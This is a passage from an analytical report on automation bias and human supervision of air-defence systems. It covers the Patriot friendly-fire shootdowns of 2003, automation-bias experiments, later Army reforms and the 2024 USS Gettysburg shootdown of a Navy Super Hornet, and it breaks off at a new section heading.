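Researchers had described the weakness of human monitoring before Patriot entered service in January 1984. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, presented "Ironies of Automation" at a conference in September 1982 and published it the following year. Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers often see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they try to remove the operator from the system. But designers also make mistakes, and they leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Hawley later found the same fault in Patriot.

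Bainbridge also warned that automated systems might be "riding on the skills of former manual operators", because the first people to supervise a new system have usually done the job by hand and their successors have not. Something similar may have happened with Patriot. The Army reported in a 2003 briefing that tactical control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". The Army attributed this to the narrow focus of training rather than to automation, so the case fits Bainbridge's prediction only in part.

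By the late 1990s, researchers had named most of the problems that investigators later found. Hawley and colleagues cite work on automation bias by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka (1996). Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) distinguished "misuse", which is relying on automation too much; "disuse", which is ignoring it when it could help, often after too many false alarms; and "abuse", which is automating tasks without considering the effect on the people who remain. The RAF Board's description of crews who learned to trust the system resembles misuse. Echo Battery's crew, who stopped trusting their screens after White's death, had moved towards disuse, although with good reason.

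This research predicted that people monitoring a usually reliable machine will miss some of its mistakes. It came mostly from cockpits, power stations and laboratories, and it could not show how often a Patriot crew would miss a mistake or which mistakes the software would make. An Army official could reasonably have asked for evidence from soldiers at Patriot consoles.

### The 1992 paper and the simulator the Army didn't finish

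Hawley wrote his 1992 paper to persuade the people who developed Patriot and its training to be cautious about automatic mode. He recalls that he "got nowhere". The Army Research Laboratory issued a report with the same title, *The Human Side of Automation*, in 2005, but it does not reliably show what he wrote in 1992. It discusses the 2003 shootdowns and cites later research, and readers cannot tell which passages come from the 1992 paper.

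Hawley's June 1994 report is better evidence of what he thought before the war. In it he described how designers of automated systems had tried to keep operators alert by making them write regular log entries, but found that people could do this without thinking about what they wrote. He saw little difference between writing these entries and pressing buttons in response to the machine's decisions, as Patriot operators did in semi-automatic mode. "Positive control," he wrote, "implies considerably more than perfunctory participation".

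The 1994 report clearly describes ratification, nine years before the invasion. The passage concerns semi-automatic mode, which Hawley later treated as safer than automatic mode and which the battery that shot down the Tornado was probably using. His later recollections focus on the dangers of automatic mode, so the report matches the Tornado case more closely than his own summary of his warnings would suggest.

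In the 1994 report, Hawley also cited research showing that operators can easily lose track of which mode an automated system is in. According to his later account, the tactical director in the F/A-18 case made this mistake when ordering the launchers to ready. But in 1994 he was discussing a proposed system that would let operators adjust the level of automation during a battle. He thought the idea promising enough to investigate, even though it would have given operators more modes to remember.

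The 1994 report predicted that an operator might approve the machine's choice without judging it, but it did not mention friendly fire or software that labels jets as missiles.

Hawley's team was building a simulator to study such questions. It ran on a personal computer and would have let researchers vary how much of an engagement the machine controlled and record how well the operators performed. The first version was ready in January 1993. The third, due in April 1994, was to support experiments with soldiers, but the contract ended for lack of funds and the experiments never took place. They would have given the Army some measurements of how its operators supervised a machine, though they might not have exposed the 2003 errors, since the plan was to study flexible automation rather than false labels.

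Few people are likely to have read the warning. According to a notice at the front, the report had no primary distribution beyond the Pentagon's technical library, so readers had to know it existed and ask for a copy.

### The lesson of the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew thought the climbing airliner was an Iranian F-14 descending towards them. The Navy's investigators found that the ship's Aegis combat system had measured the aircraft's altitude correctly, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read the data. The Navy looked at ways to show changes in altitude more clearly. In 1990 it began a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which studied how teams judge ambiguous contacts and how better displays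 and training could help them.

The lesson was that a combat system can work as designed and still lead to disaster, so the Navy had to study the crew and the equipment together. Patriot shared many features with Aegis, but when Hawley searched two decades of human-factors documents on Patriot, he found no mention of the Vincennes. He also found no discussion of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident or of an air traffic control system that the US government had abandoned in the 1990s after spending $3.5 billion, although human-factors specialists had discussed all three cases widely.

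Hawley's explanation is that the specialists who assessed Patriot kept treating it as a manually operated weapon as it became more automated. A team that thinks its job is to check switches and screens has little reason to study an accident involving a whole crew's judgement. No public document shows that anyone in the Patriot programme considered the Navy's lesson and rejected it.

The lesson was also easy to misread. The Vincennes crew made their mistake despite correct information from the ship's computer, so an Army officer could have concluded that operators should trust computers more. In the Patriot shootdowns, the operators believed a computer that was wrong. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a later study of air defence systems, treats these shootdowns and that of Iran Air 655 as related cases, but the connection was much harder to see before 2003.

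### What 20 years of assessments measured

Hawley began his search after the Army official responsible for Patriot's requirements asked how specialists could have worked on the system for more than 20 years and missed so much. Their work came under MANPRINT (Manpower and Personnel Integration), the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it. The Army set up the programme in the mid-1980s, after Patriot had entered service.

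The early assessments compared Patriot's controls, displays and symbols with a military design standard, and relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews with experienced users. These methods can show whether an operator can read a symbol and reach the right switch, but they are much less useful for finding out whether the operator would notice that a legible symbol was wrong. Users' opinions could not fill this gap, because people new to a system's functions often, in Hawley's words, "don't know what they don't know".

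The methods changed little as the software took over more of the work. Hawley found that earlier test results had begun to show performance problems like those of 2003, but the specialists "did not raise a red flag". The usual response was to call each problem an isolated training issue that the Army's schools or units could fix later. Most never received any attention.

When testers called a problem a training issue, it could appear in their report without anyone having to solve it. If they found a fault in the equipment, the programme's manager had to produce a plan for correcting it before the Army would release the system, and an independent evaluator monitored progress. The evaluator could not demand a similar plan from the commands that trained soldiers. Hawley observed this arrangement in a test after the war, and it may have worked differently in earlier years.

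MANPRINT's structure made this worse because separate specialists handled equipment design, staffing and training. Whether a crew could supervise the software was a question that involved all three, and it "fell through the cracks".

The most important gap was that the Army had not tested its assumption that operators would catch the software's classification errors. Even if it had known the software's error rate exactly, it could not have calculated the risk to friendly aircraft without knowing how many errors operators caught. For example, if the software mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile and operators catch 90 per cent of these errors, one aircraft in 10,000 will be in danger. If operators catch only 10 per cent, nine in 10,000 will be.

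The exercises could have helped answer this question. Soldiers were at the consoles when Patriot "shot down" friendly aircraft, so each simulated kill was a failure by both the software and the crew. The results were therefore evidence against relying on operators to catch mistakes, as well as evidence about identification equipment, which is how the public accounts treat them. To estimate how often operators succeeded, the Army would also have needed to count the errors they caught.

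Hawley's review has its own weaknesses. He published no list of the assessments he read, no count of the problems he found in them and no dates for when the problems appeared. He tried to avoid judging earlier work by later standards, but he was looking for the causes of accidents he already knew about. He concedes that specialists may have noticed the supervision and training issues without writing them down.

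Other reports had criticised military testing in general. In December 2000 the Defense Science Board found "growing evidence" of inadequate testing even in the Pentagon's largest programmes, according to DOT&E's annual report for 2001. This finding raised concern about all major weapons rather than Patriot in particular.

### How closely the warnings matched the shootdowns

| What went wrong in 2003 | Nearest earlier warning | Where the evidence survives |
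|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft not identified by IFF | Low identification rates in exercises | Official summaries written after the war |
| Patriot unit engaged friendly aircraft | Tests in the early 1990s; exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002 | A 1996 Pentagon report; official statements after the war |
| Software labelled a jet a missile | Misclassified tracks in operational tests, of an unspecified kind | Hawley's 2007 review |
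| Crew accepted a wrong label | Research from 1983 onwards; Hawley on rote button-pressing in 1994 | Published before the war |
| Radar showed a missile that did not exist | Patriots fired at false targets in 1991 | A 2004 broadcast |
| Director forgot or did not know the mode | General remark about losing track of modes, 1994 | Published before the war |
| Readying a launcher fired a missile | None found | Not applicable |

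Someone who had all this evidence in early 2003 could have predicted that Patriot would sometimes target a friendly aircraft that did not respond to IFF, and that the crew might not stop the engagement. That prediction would have been specific enough to justify tighter missile criteria and return routes that avoided the batteries. But the evidence was scattered among test officials, exercise staff and psychologists, and there is no record of anyone combining it.

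Nobody appears to have predicted that a jet descending to land would match the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Interference between Patriot radars was also hard to foresee from peacetime training. John Pike, a defence analyst, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together. The most specific warning came in Kuwait, where false missile tracks were appearing on soldiers' screens before the invasion began.

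After 22 March the Army had much stronger evidence than any exercise could provide. Cirincione told the Los Angeles Times that the Army should have stood Patriot down until it understood why the system was shooting at planes. That would have left troops exposed to the ballistic missiles Iraq was still launching. Coyle suggested "much more restrictive rules of engagement" if Patriot could not tell a missile from an airplane. Such rules would have kept the batteries available while making it harder to fire based on a label alone.

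## Experiments on whether people check a machine's recommendation

Hawley's team never ran its planned experiments on how soldiers supervise a machine. The available measurements come mostly from students, airline pilots, members of the public, cadets and Israeli military personnel, and most of the tasks had little to do with missile defence. These measurements still help show what makes people more or less likely to check a machine.

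### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists distinguish two errors that people make with automation. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation from the machine. If an operator authorised the shot at the Tornado, that was a commission error. The tactical director's mistake in the F/A-18 case was closer to an omission error, since apparently nothing alerted the director that the system was in automatic mode.

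Skitka and Mosier tested for both errors in a 1999 experiment with Mark Burdick. Students did a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and some without. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Students using it responded to 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students without a computer responded to 97 per cent of the same events. When the computer recommended the wrong action, students followed it about two times in three, even though other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

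In another study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. The Army relied on a second operator at the Patriot console to protect friendly aircraft, but a second person may add little protection if both people trust the same computer. The researchers also taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. This training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, so similar training might have helped the crew that fired at the Tornado more than it would have helped the tactical director.

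In a 2004 paper that was mainly a review of earlier work, Cummings applied this research to time-critical military systems. She argued that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution, and that a short deadline makes this worse.

### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

The study closest to the 2003 cases in its participants and subject came from the US Army Research Institute. In *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) describe a computer course meant to teach new operators how experts think about difficult air battles. They cite the 2003 shootdowns as the clearest sign of the training problem they wanted to address.

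The course has five modules of increasing difficulty. In each one, the soldier looks at still images of a radar screen and a page of data about the situation, then chooses or ranks possible actions and marks the facts that mattered most. The program compares these answers with the consensus of a panel of experienced Patriot personnel. For ranked answers, it squares the difference between the soldier's ranking and the panel's for each option and adds up the results, so a total of zero means complete agreement. If the panel ranked an option first and the soldier ranked it third, that option adds four points.

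Twenty soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, tried the course, spending a little over two hours on it. Thirteen were tactical control assistants, the enlisted operators in a Patriot crew, and four were warrant officers. No commissioned officers took part, although lieutenants often fill the officer's seat. Average scores fell from 76 per cent in the first module to 64 per cent in the second, then to 53, 42 and 48 per cent in the last three. (The final score should probably be 39 per cent, because the total used to calculate it is smaller than the number of items in that module's three problems.) The problems became harder and the program gave less help as the course went on, so the falling scores don't mean that the soldiers learned nothing.

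After the course, the soldiers rated their skills in 11 areas, both before the course and at present. Their ratings rose significantly in six areas, such as setting priorities for engaging targets, which went from 4.28 to 5.06 on a scale of 0 to 7. The rating for countering "erroneous classification of tracks", the skill most relevant to 2003, rose from 3.72 to 4.33, which narrowly missed significance. Even the six significant results are fragile, because with 11 comparisons one could easily reach significance by chance. None of the six would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment that divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons.

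Graves and colleagues had no control group and did not test the soldiers' performance on Patriot equipment after the course. They acknowledge that they could not say whether the course improved decisions in real operations.

The scores measure agreement with experts, which is not the same as catching a machine's mistake. If the experts trusted a label too much, the course would reward soldiers for doing the same. Some soldiers disputed the experts' answers, and one pointed out that his battery's procedures differed from the panel's assumptions. The published scores also don't separate out any cases where the system mislabelled a friendly aircraft.

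The course made checking easier than it is in a real battery. The data were all on one page, whereas a Patriot operator has to call them up through switches and tabs, and good answers mattered more than quick ones. A soldier who scored well could use the evidence when it was already on the screen, but might not go looking for it with a missile apparently a minute away.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

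Larger experiments have measured how people respond to advice that is sometimes wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. In each of the ten test rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

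In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct. Participants could then change their answer, and they did so 23 per cent of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to be impressed but not enough to recognise its limits. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice followed this pattern:

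| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These figures measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them, since a switch from a wrong answer to a right one also counts as reliance. The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. Many of them had no sound judgement of their own to abandon, so their switching is weak evidence of whether a competent operator would abandon one.

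Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they looked at the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 8.3 per cent of rounds and the survey group in 18.2 per cent.

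Both figures probably understate how often wrong advice made people abandon a correct answer. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could change someone's mind only if their first answer was right. During practice, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If each group did as well in the test rounds as in practice, wrong advice made cadets abandon about 11 per cent of their correct answers, and the public about 35 per cent.

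Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets all attended one American academy, West Point, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, when AI tools were much more widely used. West Point may have taught them to check, or it may have admitted people who were already good at this kind of task.

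Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, even though its advice was no more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which would be reasonable outside the laboratory. In the experiment, however, the cadets were responding to the adviser's reputation, much as Patriot crews had after the 1991 Gulf War.

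### When people reject good advice

Recent studies often call the disuse of good advice algorithm aversion. In missile defence, it could mean letting a real missile through.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice 44.4 per cent of the time and the public 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. These percentages are probably misleading. They are supposed to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which makes about 519 rounds with advice. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, so it seems to include nearly all of these. If so, cadets whose first answer was right, and matched the AI's advice, were counted as rejecting correct advice.

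Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of an AI system for choosing targets. Shereshevsky (2026), who carried out the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, also describes it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

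The comparison shows that participants did not favour a machine over a person, but they might have approved too many strikes recommended by both, so it doesn't show that they could tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Similarly, extra information that makes people more willing to approve a machine's recommendations is an improvement only if those recommendations are right.

Behaviour in the field may also differ. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) asked whether the participants were more careful because researchers were watching. The reader quoted the paper's reference to reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hasty approvals were probably wrong, so those reports are weak evidence against the experiment.

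A more basic difference is the consequence of refusing. An officer who refuses to approve an air strike can usually reconsider later, and refusing is the cautious choice if civilians are nearby. If a Patriot operator refuses to fire at a real missile, the operator and the people the battery is protecting may die. Aversion to a machine's advice on air strikes is therefore poor evidence that a Patriot crew would be equally sceptical when the system classifies a target as a missile.

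### What makes people check more or less

A machine's good record can make people check its recommendations less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, note that earlier experiments found that false alarms and missed events had different effects. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when a machine raises an alarm, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it raises none. A crew that had seen many false missile tracks, as Echo's crew had, might become slow to act on a real one but still trust an empty screen.

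Horowitz and Kahn's participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds could have both less time and a completely hidden feature, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from time pressure. The crew that shot down the Tornado were short of both time and information.

Showing people the underlying data helps only if they look at it. The students in the 1999 experiment had accurate instruments and often followed the computer anyway. According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs encourage people to verify the machine's output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. This gives reason to doubt that the data tab on Patriot's consoles was an adequate safeguard, because an operator had no reason to press it without already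 suspecting the label.

Holding people accountable has a less certain effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots trained on cockpits with electronic displays. Making some of them formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make mistakes. The researchers noticed this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. The experiment gives little reason to expect that reprimanding the tactical director would have made other officers more vigilant.

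The pilots also tended to "remember" evidence that had not been there if they would have expected to see it. The same error could have affected the 2003 inquiries, because an operator who honestly recalled several signs of an incoming missile might have seen only the label.

Skill at the task makes people more willing to stick to their own judgement. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who got every practice question right switched their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. But long experience does not always prevent mistakes. Another study by Mosier's team found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues found that experienced US Navy tactical officers, using the ship displays of the time, periodically lost track of the situation in demanding test scenarios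 near a coast.

### Applying the results to a Patriot crew

The direction of these effects is more likely than their size to carry over to a Patriot crew. A crew with more skill and better evidence would probably catch more false labels, but none of the percentages is an estimate of how many it would catch.

One reason is that people in the aircraft experiments made their own identification before they saw the AI's advice, so they could compare the two. A Patriot operator usually saw the software's label first and might never have formed a separate opinion. The cadets' 8.3 per cent measures how often people gave up their own view for a wrong one, not how often people without a view accept a wrong label. Patriot crews could have accepted wrong labels at a much higher rate.

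Nobody in the survey experiments risked killing a friendly pilot or being killed by a missile. Fear might make a person check more carefully, or it might make them fire sooner, and these experiments can't show which. The experiments also left out the long wait that comes before most decisions in air defence. The cadets finished the survey in a median of 12 minutes, so they had little time to get bored.

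The participants were also free to ignore the advice, whereas the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation instructs soldiers in its standing procedures to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the resulting errors come from that decision and not from any individual's automation bias. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory.

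Rare errors are the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. In the aircraft experiments, about half the advice was wrong, so participants had little chance to get used to a reliable machine. The 236 cadets saw 10 aircraft each, or 2,360 in all. If one label in 1,000 had been wrong, which would be more realistic, they would have met two or three errors between them. To estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share of errors that people catch, researchers could need about 96 errors, and therefore about 96,000 labels at that rate. They could save time by making errors more common, but participants would then learn to expect them.

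## Changes to Patriot after 2003 and later friendly-fire cases

Investigators of the 2003 shootdowns blamed some combination of automatic operation, crews' excessive trust in the system, inadequate training and poor communication links between units. If they were right, fixing these problems should have made Patriot safer, and other forces with the same weaknesses should have had similar accidents. Later events offer some evidence on both points, though they were not controlled experiments.

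### The Air Force takes away the authority to fire

The first change came during the war, after Lieutenant White's death, when the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery could engage only if the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot. As Hawley points out, there is often no time to ask for approval when a ballistic missile is on its way, so the decision more or less removed Patriot from combat. The coalition suffered no harm from this only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

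Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft during the invasion, but it didn't launch at anything else either, so this is little evidence of whether its crews or software had improved. Luck could also explain it. If nothing had changed and about half the sorties were still to come, the campaign's rate of one shootdown per 20,000 sorties would have produced one more on average, with a more than one-in-three chance of none.

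The new rule gave the decision to someone with a wider view of the air battle. In the Tornado case, it might have prevented the shootdown mainly through delay rather than better judgement. The crew had only a slow radio relay to their battalion. They might still have been waiting for an answer when the jet levelled off and the software stopped labelling it a missile, but the same delay would have let a real missile through.

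The rule offered less protection against an accident like the one that killed White. The tactical director in that case did not know that readying the launchers would fire a missile, and so would have had no reason to ask for permission. The rule would have helped only if it also led commanders to take batteries out of automatic mode.

In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot.

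### The 2006 test of the new software

The Army's main technical remedy was a software package, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), meant to correct many of the faults found in Iraq. A unit trained on it from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 for an operational test, and Hawley's team evaluated how well the soldiers and the system worked together.

The Army also used the test to try a new way of deciding when to fire. It added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion's command post, similar in concept to a Navy cruiser's combat information center, where the crew follow the battle and control the ship's weapons. If the idea worked, the new center would replace the existing arrangement between the battery's control station and the battalion's command shelter as the "trigger-puller." Hawley saw the change as an implicit admission that two people in a van could no longer do the job.

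The center had to give its staff a better picture of the air battle and still let them decide in time. These aims partly conflict, because comparing more information usually takes longer.

According to Hawley and Mares, the unit completed its scheduled training events for the test, but individuals and crews did not reach their performance objectives. Hawley adds that the training had inadequate standards and poor feedback, and did not focus enough on the air battles the unit would face in the test.

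During the test, crews again made simulated attacks on friendly aircraft. Hawley describes these attacks, and the conditions that lead to them, as "all-too-frequent". The conditions included dropped tracks, lost network connections and tracks that the system had matched wrongly.

The results suggest that new software and a new command post were not enough. They fit Hawley's view that training mattered but don't prove it, because a well-trained crew might also have made mistakes with dropped tracks and a broken network. The poor training also made it hard to judge the Fire Coordination Center, because testers couldn't tell whether the center or the unit's lack of preparation was at fault. To separate the two, they would have needed to run well-prepared and poorly prepared crews through the same scenarios, with and without the center.

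Hawley also gives no number of fratricides and no comparison with the old software, so PDB-6 could have halved the error rate and still produced too many errors.

The Army Evaluation Center reached a similar conclusion, finding that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. This support is useful because Hawley had been arguing for better training before the test began, although the center probably drew partly on his team's observations.

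The request to release the software nevertheless contained what Hawley calls the usual "all is well with the system" comments, and mostly left out the human problems. One reason may be that the Army's testers classified soldiers' performance as a "supportability" issue, separate from the system's performance. Under that classification, a missile system could pass its test even if its operators kept choosing the wrong targets.

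### What had changed by 2017

In 2007 Hawley thought that improvements were on the way. He listed the Fire Coordination Center, a planned integrated battle command system, better preparation for tests, and a move from crew drills to training that made soldiers think. Ten years later, his assessment was mixed:

| Area | What had changed by 2017 | What had not |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the system | The Army accepted that Patriot is not always right | Units still lacked the constant wariness of the safest organisations |
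| Decision to fire | More oversight of engagement decisions | Supervising automatic operation remained very hard for people |
| Training content | Events like those of 2003; practice in querying the system's labels | Mostly additions to old courses; recommended new approaches not adopted |
| Training time and experience | No major improvement reported | Courses not much longer; operators still moved on too soon |
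| Operational tests | No improvement reported | Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred |

The incidents in tests were most common when operators met situations they had not seen or trained for. Hawley and Mares had warned in 2007 that adding the anomalies of 2003 to training scenarios would not be enough, because those were only examples of a larger class and the next surprise might be different. By 2017 the Army had added such events but changed little else, so crews may have learned only how to handle those particular events.

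This is the best evidence since the war for the training part of the diagnosis, because Hawley and Mares made the prediction before they knew the outcome. But Hawley himself reported that it had come true, and he gave no error rates. The tests also don't show that longer or different training would have done better, since the Army hadn't tried it.

Patriot crews could train well beyond the Army's qualification standard. Hawley and Mares describe one Patriot battalion's certification programme, in which four advanced stages follow the Table VIII qualification, the last of the intermediate stages. The computer course that Graves and colleagues tried out in 2017 included some harder cases but took only about two hours.

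Hawley also blames the way the Pentagon develops weapons. It fixes detailed requirements at the start and leaves most serious testing until the system is nearly complete. If testing shows that people can't supervise the system, there is rarely enough time or money to redesign it. This helps explain why the same human problems could keep appearing in tests without stopping a release.

By 2017 Hawley regarded accidents like those of 2003 as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a complex system's own characteristics make inevitable. This view is more pessimistic than his team's in 2004 and harder to test. If some accidents will happen whatever the Army does, another accident does not show that its reforms failed. Only a change in the accident rate could show whether the reforms worked, and the public accounts of these tests don't give that rate.

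Hawley's assessment is now nearly ten years old, so it is weak evidence about how today's Patriot crews would perform.

### The Navy's Aegis as the better example

People who think the Army mismanaged Patriot often cite Aegis, the Navy's combat system for cruisers and destroyers. Like Patriot, Aegis links a powerful radar to computers and missiles and can carry out much of an engagement automatically. They argue that the Navy learned to manage this automation after USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

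According to Hawley and Mares, the Navy concluded from more than ten years of research that good decisions depend mainly on situation awareness, an accurate understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. It also found that operators need considerable expertise to develop this awareness, and that better displays can't make up for a lack of skill. Aegis crews therefore had to practise adapting to ambiguous situations, and ships had to train whole teams as well as individuals.

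Hawley and Mares thought the Army should learn the same lessons as the Navy, and the Fire Coordination Center's layout was partly based on that of an Aegis ship. But their comparison covers the Navy's conclusions about training and doesn't include error rates for Aegis and Patriot crews, so it can't show how much safer the Navy's approach was or how consistently the Navy followed it.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

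In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was protecting. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group. The pilot and weapons officer ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

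The case closely resembles the 2003 shootdowns, with the important difference that real missiles were arriving that night. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes an official as saying that the carrier's strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones. If those were the group's only targets besides the friendly aircraft, a third of the aircraft and missiles it fired at were friendly.

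That share is misleading because it covers only the night of the accident. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. Two mistaken engagements against 200 attacks come to about 1 per cent, compared with Patriot's 18 per cent in Iraq. But the Navy faced far more real attacks than the Patriot batteries did, which by itself would lower the friendly share.

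The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found intermittent failures in the cruiser's IFF equipment and in Link 16, the data link that should have shown where friendly aircraft were. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was not working. An early-warning plane overhead had radar problems, and the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage until shortly before the shooting so that its helicopter could land.

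Observers aboard Gettysburg also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so when the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", the crew had little reason to think they might be friendly. As with the Tornado, people relied on an identification system without knowing that it had failed.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Before any launch, he writes, the ship automatically sends an encrypted IFF query, and it cannot fire at an aircraft that gives a valid reply. But faulty software sometimes held up IFF replies, along with the jets' own position reports and messages from the ship's electronic warfare operators. One of those operators had recognised the jet by its radar emissions and apparently reported this by pressing a button, but the report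 got stuck in the computer.

Eyer wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so some of these details may be wrong. But Navy officials later confirmed that a software problem involving IFF had affected ships across the fleet. They said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shootdown. Eyer also wrote that the Navy had not told the ship about its software faults. If so, the Navy had repeated the Army's failure to tell Patriot crews about known software errors.

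Gettysburg's captain had much more help than a Patriot crew, including a full combat information center and senior officers elsewhere in the strike group who could overrule him. The investigation, as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, found that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also found that people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the investigation as citing "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly.

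The information did not reach the captain in a form that changed his mind. The Navy calls what was missing "forceful backup", which means that a subordinate who sees a mistake must keep speaking up until someone responds. According to Eyer, somebody aboard the carrier said over the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough to be heard through the noise.

Others had the power to intervene. The admiral commanding the strike group exercised what Eyer calls "command by negation", under which subordinates act unless a superior stops them. This resembles the "management by exception" that the Army prescribed for Patriot. After the first report of the engagement, the officer running the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, even though someone had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The investigation concluded that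 the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

Psychologists usually describe the difficulty of vetoing a mistake in time as a problem of supervising machines. In this case, senior officers had the same difficulty supervising a ship's crew. A more senior person added to watch a Patriot battery might therefore have it too.

The shootdown is strong evidence that having a human make the final decision does not stop friendly fire. It is weaker evidence against Hawley's fuller diagnosis, because Gettysburg lacked much of what the Navy's research had recommended. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's mission. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training among the causes.

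This kind of reasoning risks explaining away every failure, because after any accident at a well-regarded organisation, critics can say that its people were not expert enough or did not work as a team. The seven days are more persuasive than most such explanations because the Navy could have counted them before anyone fired. But other ships may have spent just as long away from their strike groups without shooting at friendly jets, and the published accounts don't compare them.

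The case also shows that a service's reputation is a poor guide to how a particular crew will perform. Hawley cites aircraft carrier flight decks as an example of unusually reliable organisations. But five months after the Gettysburg shootdown, Truman lost another Super Hornet when an arresting cable failed during a landing. Tired and poorly supervised sailors had reassembled the gear incorrectly.

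The Navy has since corrected the software and begun 15 training initiatives. If friendly fire becomes rarer, it will be hard to tell which of these changes caused the decline.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

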